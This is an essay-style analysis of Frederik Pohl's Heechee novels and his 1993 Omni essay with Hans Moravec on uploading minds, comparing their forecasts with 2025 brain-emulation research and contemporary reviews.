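Everything known about the Foe's reasons comes from Albert, whom they have altered. He says they are present in his program as he speaks, and he once starts to call their experience "ours" before correcting himself. He begs Broadhead to do all he can to stop people from interfering with the plan, although he tells Cassata that weapons are useless against it. He never asked the Foe how they came to want a new universe.

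The battle is the best evidence for Albert's account. The Foe carried a fleet across fifty thousand light years without hurting anyone, so they could have killed everyone aboard, and they seem to have little need to deceive people so weak. They therefore probably mean no harm for now. But the battle does not confirm the reasons Albert gives, or show that the Foe would be as patient if humanity chose to remain biological.

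Pohl makes the question of trust harder in the last pages. On the flight, Broadhead had found himself before a golden throne, where a figure calling itself God told him that he was stubborn, vain and often stupid, and that it was very pleased with him. When Broadhead later asked whether Albert was God, Albert would say only that the display came from the same data banks as his own image. Albert suggested that a shared God might be the vector sum of the qualities that humans, Heechee and machine minds all regard as just, moral and loving. Broadhead, a lifelong atheist, said that this did not answer his question.

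At the end, that other voice speaks through Albert again and says that the Others are his children too. Pohl does not settle whether the speaker is God, the Foe, or a simulation. If it is God, the Foe matter as much as the people they killed, but that does not excuse the killings. If it is the Foe, they are vouching for themselves. Broadhead accepts that he may never get his answers and wonders whether it is enough to keep asking.

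### What reviewers made of it

The first reviews disagreed about the novel's pace. Kirkus Reviews called it "the dullest of the lot", complained of chunks of cosmology and a subplot that fizzles, and recommended it "strictly for Heechee addicts". Publishers Weekly disliked the "cute aliens and wise-guy computer programs" but thought Broadhead hurried the reader from planet to planet "in the best Pohl fashion". The British critic David Langford reviewed it favourably in 1988.

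A blogger who reread the book years later found it slow but thought this was partly deliberate, to show the difference between stored people and flesh people. That is plausible, since Broadhead keeps complaining about waiting for flesh people to finish a sentence. The explanation works better for the party than for the lectures on cosmology, which Broadhead himself stops listening to. The blogger also found the ending an anticlimax. The plot makes that hard to avoid, because the Foe study the five minds during the flight, before anyone on board knows the Foe are there, and nothing Broadhead does in the battle affects the result.

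## What did Pohl add after 1987, and did he think it could happen?

Pohl's next Heechee book, *The Gateway Trip*, adds little about stored minds. Its nine short pieces are mostly background, and Publishers Weekly's review describes them as "glossings on the Heechee novels".

The opening piece of *Los exploradores de Pórtico* (Pohl, 2000), Victoria Simó's Spanish translation, retells the Heechee's disappointing search for company on prehistoric Earth. Pohl also brings back the Sluggards, and now a visitor has to wait a week for one of them to say a word. At the ratio of 76,000 to one worked out from *The Annals*, a week would feel like eight seconds to a Sluggard, so either Sluggards speak slowly even by their own standards or Pohl had changed the ratio again.

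In the novella, "The Merchants of Venus", Audee Walthers shows tourists around the Heechee tunnels on Venus and needs a new liver he cannot afford. He hopes to get the money from Boyce Cochenour, a surly, apparently rich client who wants to dig for artifacts illegally but turns out to be as short of money as Walthers. Nobody in the story can have their mind stored, so Walthers must either pay for the operation or die.

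Publishers Weekly praised the novella's "zip and humor". Kirkus Reviews also praised the novella, but compared the rest of *The Gateway Trip* to an author's notes and called the book "only the skeleton of something better".

### A comb in the brain

In November 1993, *Omni* magazine published *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), an essay on how a real mind might move into a machine. Pohl wrote it with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of the essay is a story about "you", a person nearly ninety years old with six months to live, whose doctor offers a "mind transplant".

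Surgeons open the patient's skull and expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Pohl and Moravec say that it has half a billion fibres. Computer specialists then slide in a very fine comb, with about a hundred thousand teeth and a hundred thousand electrical contacts on each tooth:

100,000 teeth × 100,000 contacts = 10 billion contacts, or 20 for each fibre.

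The teeth slip between the fibres without cutting them, and the operation takes about eight hours. The patient goes home wearing a helmet with a built-in computer. At first the computer only passes signals between the halves of the brain and records them, but it gradually uses them to build a model of the patient's mind. When the model is nearly complete, the computer adds signals of its own, which can drown out the brain's if necessary. By then the patient can recite fifty years of company accounts from memory. As the brain fails, the computer takes over its work, and when the brain dies the mind carries on in the machine.

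Pohl and Moravec have no doubt that the stored mind is the same person. They argue that the computer remembers what you remember and worries about what worries you, so "It is you." They compare the stored person to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed and spoke through a synthesizer but was obviously still Hawking. However, Hawking still thought with his own brain, so the comparison shows only that a person can do without a working body.

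Life in the machine resembles life in *The Annals*. You can drink a Campari on a simulated Champs-Élysées, dive on a simulated Great Barrier Reef or live in an invented world, such as "the Heechee Universe". The sex is better than it was in the body. Living friends, unlike stored ones, seem slow and dull, because you do in seconds what takes your "meat friends" hours. If that means one second for each hour, you live 3,600 times faster, a quarter of the speed estimated for Broadhead.

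In Pohl and Moravec's scenario, you still have a job, unlike Broadhead. Just before your hundredth birthday, the head of your company tells you that stored people no longer have to retire. You turn down her offer to stay on and explore Pluto for NASA instead, which wants astronauts who need no food or air. Pohl and Moravec write that you have all eternity, "as long as you go on paying your utility bills".

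The main difference from the novels is how the mind gets into the machine. Broadhead dies, and then Essie stores him. The patient in *Omni* has no such gap, because the machine takes over his brain's work a little at a time while he is awake. This makes it easier to believe that he is the same person at the end. But the helmet holds a nearly complete model of him while his brain is still healthy. If someone took the helmet away and left it running, there would be two of him. Pohl and Moravec do not discuss copies, although Pohl had filled *The Annals* with them.

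### Which author believed what?

Moravec had written about copies at length on his own. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer. The patient can press a button to switch between the real tissue and the simulated version, and should feel no difference. Afterwards he can think a thousand times faster, make copies of himself and merge their memories.

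Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* also describes the corpus callosum method and defends copying in detail. He favors pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in their body, over body identity, the view that a person is the particular matter their body is made of. On this view, two copies are the same person at the moment of copying but become different people as their experiences diverge. Destroying one immediately therefore kills nobody, but if you let both live for a year and then destroy one, you are "the murderer of a unique human being".

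By this standard, General Cassata in *The Annals* is right to feel that he is murdering a twin, because his duplicates may live through years of their own time before he destroys them.

Moravec is also much more willing than Broadhead to change a stored mind. He thinks a person running a thousand times faster would get bored, and that one of the first things to do would be to edit the program to delay the boredom. Eventually, in his view, people would swap so many memories that most of what anyone remembered would have happened to somebody else. Broadhead resists both the editing and the memory swapping.

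It seems fair to guess that Moravec contributed the surgery in *Omni* and Pohl the social life, since Pohl's stored characters had already sat in a simulated Paris café and complained about slow friends. But a joint essay does not show which author believed which part, or how seriously Pohl took the forecast. The order of the names doesn't help either, because *Omni* put Pohl first, while Carnegie Mellon's record of *Souls in Silicon* (Moravec and Pohl, 1993) puts Moravec first.

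### How far off is it?

Pohl and Moravec set their story 20 to 50 years ahead, between 2013 and 2043. They rely mostly on the growth of computing power. Machines had become a million times more powerful between 1940 and 1980, and the two writers expected computers early in the 21st century to match the brain's 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

They admit that it might take much longer. The corpus callosum does not directly reach some important parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and the cerebellum. Nerve signals are partly chemical, so soldering wires to nerve endings would not work, and nobody knew what to use instead. Still, they call it "a good gambling bet" that something like the procedure will exist within a few generations of computers.

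They leave out a problem that Moravec's own account of the corpus callosum suggests. Surgeons have cut this bundle to treat epilepsy, and the patients seemed almost unaffected, though careful tests did find differences. A patient who saw the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not with the left. Moravec concludes that each half of the brain can work by itself and uses the bundle only to coordinate with the other. If so, much of what a mind does may never pass through the bundle, and a computer monitoring it would have to guess at that activity.

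That guesswork matters because of a distinction that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The comb would collect far more than a diary holds, but the computer might still invent whatever the comb had not picked up, and the patient's family might not notice.

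The same review reports that, as of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every signal. Researchers have complete wiring maps of a roundworm with about 300 neurons and of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, according to the web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025).

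Artificial intelligence has made the mapping far cheaper. The original roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100. Even at the lower price, a human brain would be expensive:

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion.

The true cost would probably be higher with today's methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Pohl and Moravec were more accurate about computers than about brains. Large computer clusters have already run highly simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a million times Moravec's 1989 figure. Moravec was estimating what a program would need to do the brain's job, which may take much less computation than reproducing its neurons. The model would also need one to three petabytes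 of memory, or 8 to 24 million gigabits, so a literal gigabit space would be far too small for Broadhead.

The larger obstacle is that researchers don't have the data to put into such a model. They also don't know which details of a brain they can safely leave out. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Two decades from 2025 would be 2045, just after the last date in the *Omni* forecast.

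Current methods look more like Essie's than like the comb. To map the wiring, researchers have to preserve a dead brain chemically and cut it into extremely thin slices. They also need recordings of activity from living brains, because the wiring does not fully determine how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately do not address whether a personality would survive the process.

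### Would Pohl have gone?

Pohl's clearest statement about coming back from the dead is about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He was a friend of Robert Ettinger, a founder of the cryonics movement. Lepore reports in *The Iceman* that Ettinger dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he read "The Jameson Satellite". Pohl and Moravec begin their history of stored minds with the same story, in which aliens find a frozen professor and move his brain into a robot.

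The cryonics advocate Mike Darwin offered to freeze Pohl for free in 1978, and asked him again after Ettinger's death in 2011. In *Three Strikes and You're Out!*, Darwin remembers Ettinger losing his temper over Pohl's refusal. Ettinger thought Pohl was afraid of being cut off from everyone he knew, and wanted to know why Pohl didn't count the friends who would be frozen too.

Pohl answered in a blog post, *Declining Immortality Twice* (Pohl, 2011). He thanked Darwin and quoted John Dryden's version of a passage by the Roman philosopher Lucretius. Lucretius imagines that time might put a dead person's atoms back exactly as they were, and asks what that person would gain. The passage ends, "The new-made man would be another thing."

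If Pohl meant this literally, it counts against storage even more than against freezing, because a frozen man at least keeps his own brain. According to an earlier line in the passage, "we are only we" while soul and body are together. That would also rule out the comb, however gradual the transfer, and is hard to reconcile with "It is you".

Pohl was 91 by then and may have changed his mind since 1993. He may also have written the essay as enjoyable speculation, or picked the poem as a graceful way to say no. If Ettinger was right about the loneliness, Pohl had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to identity. The science fiction writer Gregory Benford replied under the post that a revived Pohl would still be Pohl.

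In a comment below Motor's Slashdot review of Pohl's last Heechee novel, *The Boy Who Would Live Forever*, a reader recalls a 1997 panel on the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon grow beyond anything people can foresee. The reader says Pohl thought the idea was stupid. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's memory and someone could reject the Singularity but still expect stored minds.

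### A preacher for sale

In his fiction, Pohl kept assuming that storage works. *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* (2004) begins with Stan Avery, a penniless young American in Istanbul, who spends his father's life insurance on a trip to Gateway. There he meets Estrella Pancorbo, and they find nothing on their first voyage. When they return, they learn that someone has worked out how to steer the ships, so nobody needs prospectors any more. They join a mission to the Core and settle among the Heechee on Forested Planet of Warm Old Star Twenty-Four.

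The danger comes from Wan, the boy who grew up with the Dead Men. He is now very rich, hates the Heechee and wants back the Old Ones he regards as his. Motor says Wan is trying to get a weapon that can destroy a star.

The Reverend Orbis McClune hates the Heechee too. He dies and becomes a stored mind, and then, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Boy Who Would Live Forever*, Wan buys him. The dead in *The Annals* had trouble owning property, while McClune is himself property. The two problems are probably connected, since a mind that owns nothing cannot buy the machine it runs on, and whoever buys the machine has power over the mind. Broadhead never has to worry about this because his wife is enormously rich.

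Wan is a plausible buyer because his childhood on the artifact taught him to treat stored people as equipment. After Wan buys him, McClune can see that Wan is mad and has to decide whether to help him or resist. He still has a conscience, although Wan presumably controls the machine McClune runs on.

Motor mentions that the novel deals with some of the "religious implications" of storing people. They are easy to see in McClune, a Christian minister who has died and woken up in a machine, thanks to a technique that came from the creatures he hates. If he is still the same man, he has died and found himself with a new owner instead of in the heaven he might have expected. If he is only a copy, the real McClune may have gone to whatever he believed in, and the machine holds someone else who remembers being him. A believer could find either answer disturbing. Broadhead, an atheist, had less at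 stake when a voice claiming to be God spoke to him.

Marc Antony is an artificial mind like Albert, but he has a reputation and a much more independent career, whereas Albert kept out of sight at the Wrinkle Rock party. Tor Publishing Group's page for *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* describes him as a chef with thousands of "living and stored clients". He is also an undercover agent who keeps watch on Wan and the Foe, so his employers apparently don't rely on the truce in *The Annals* (1987). Stored people in that book could already call up a perfect fried chicken from a file, so if they still want a chef, it is presumably for his judgement about what to serve. Wright, in *Frederik Pohl, The Boy Who Would Live Forever*, thought him one of the most interesting characters in the book.

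In the Core, humans have joined the Heechee custom of storing their dead, and the living draw on the wisdom of stored humans and Heechee alike. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* notes that people who can have their personalities preserved forever "must decide what to keep and what to give up". Stan and Estrella keep their bodies and become parents, a life that Pauline Finch, reviewing the novel for Bookreporter, calls "disarmingly 'ordinary'". They are in no hurry to be stored, although the Foe had assumed that everyone would soon want to follow Alicia Lo into storage.

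They hardly need to be. Wright and Motor both give the slowing of time in the Core as 40,000 to one, so fifty years there would last two million years outside. To the rest of the galaxy, Stan really would seem to live forever, without being stored at all. The effect is even stranger for a stored mind outside the Core that lives 14,400 times faster than flesh:

1 second for Stan = 40,000 seconds outside ≈ 11 hours outside.

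11.1 hours × 14,400 ≈ 18 years for the stored mind.

Broadhead found it hard to wait for Klara to finish a greeting. He would wait decades for Stan to say hello.

Broadhead does not appear directly in this novel, but Klara has a large part. She uses Heechee technology to watch the explosion that made the Crab Nebula and the last days of the people who lived on a planet there. Motor found the episode fascinating but thought it never really belonged in the book.

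It began as a separate story, "Hatching the Phoenix". Wright calls the novel a "fixup", a book assembled from shorter works, and he and Motor name three other parts: "From Istanbul to the Stars", "In the Steps of Heroes" and "A Home for the Old Ones". That makes four, although Pohl had published only three stories. The Istanbul and "Heroes" titles probably belong to parts of the long title story, which appeared in the anthology *Far Horizons* in 1999, according to Author Wars' *The Boy Who Would Live Forever*.

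Most reviewers liked the result but noticed that its parts were loosely connected. Publishers Weekly called it "a pure delight" and admired Pohl's "hard-won faith in humanity". Finch found it "somewhat meandering" but highly recommended it. Motor gave it eight out of ten, but thought it was disjointed and more a tour of Pohl's universe than a novel. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and called it "rich and absorbing, albeit undramatic". The Kirkus reviewer thought there was room for at least one more book, but Pohl never wrote it.
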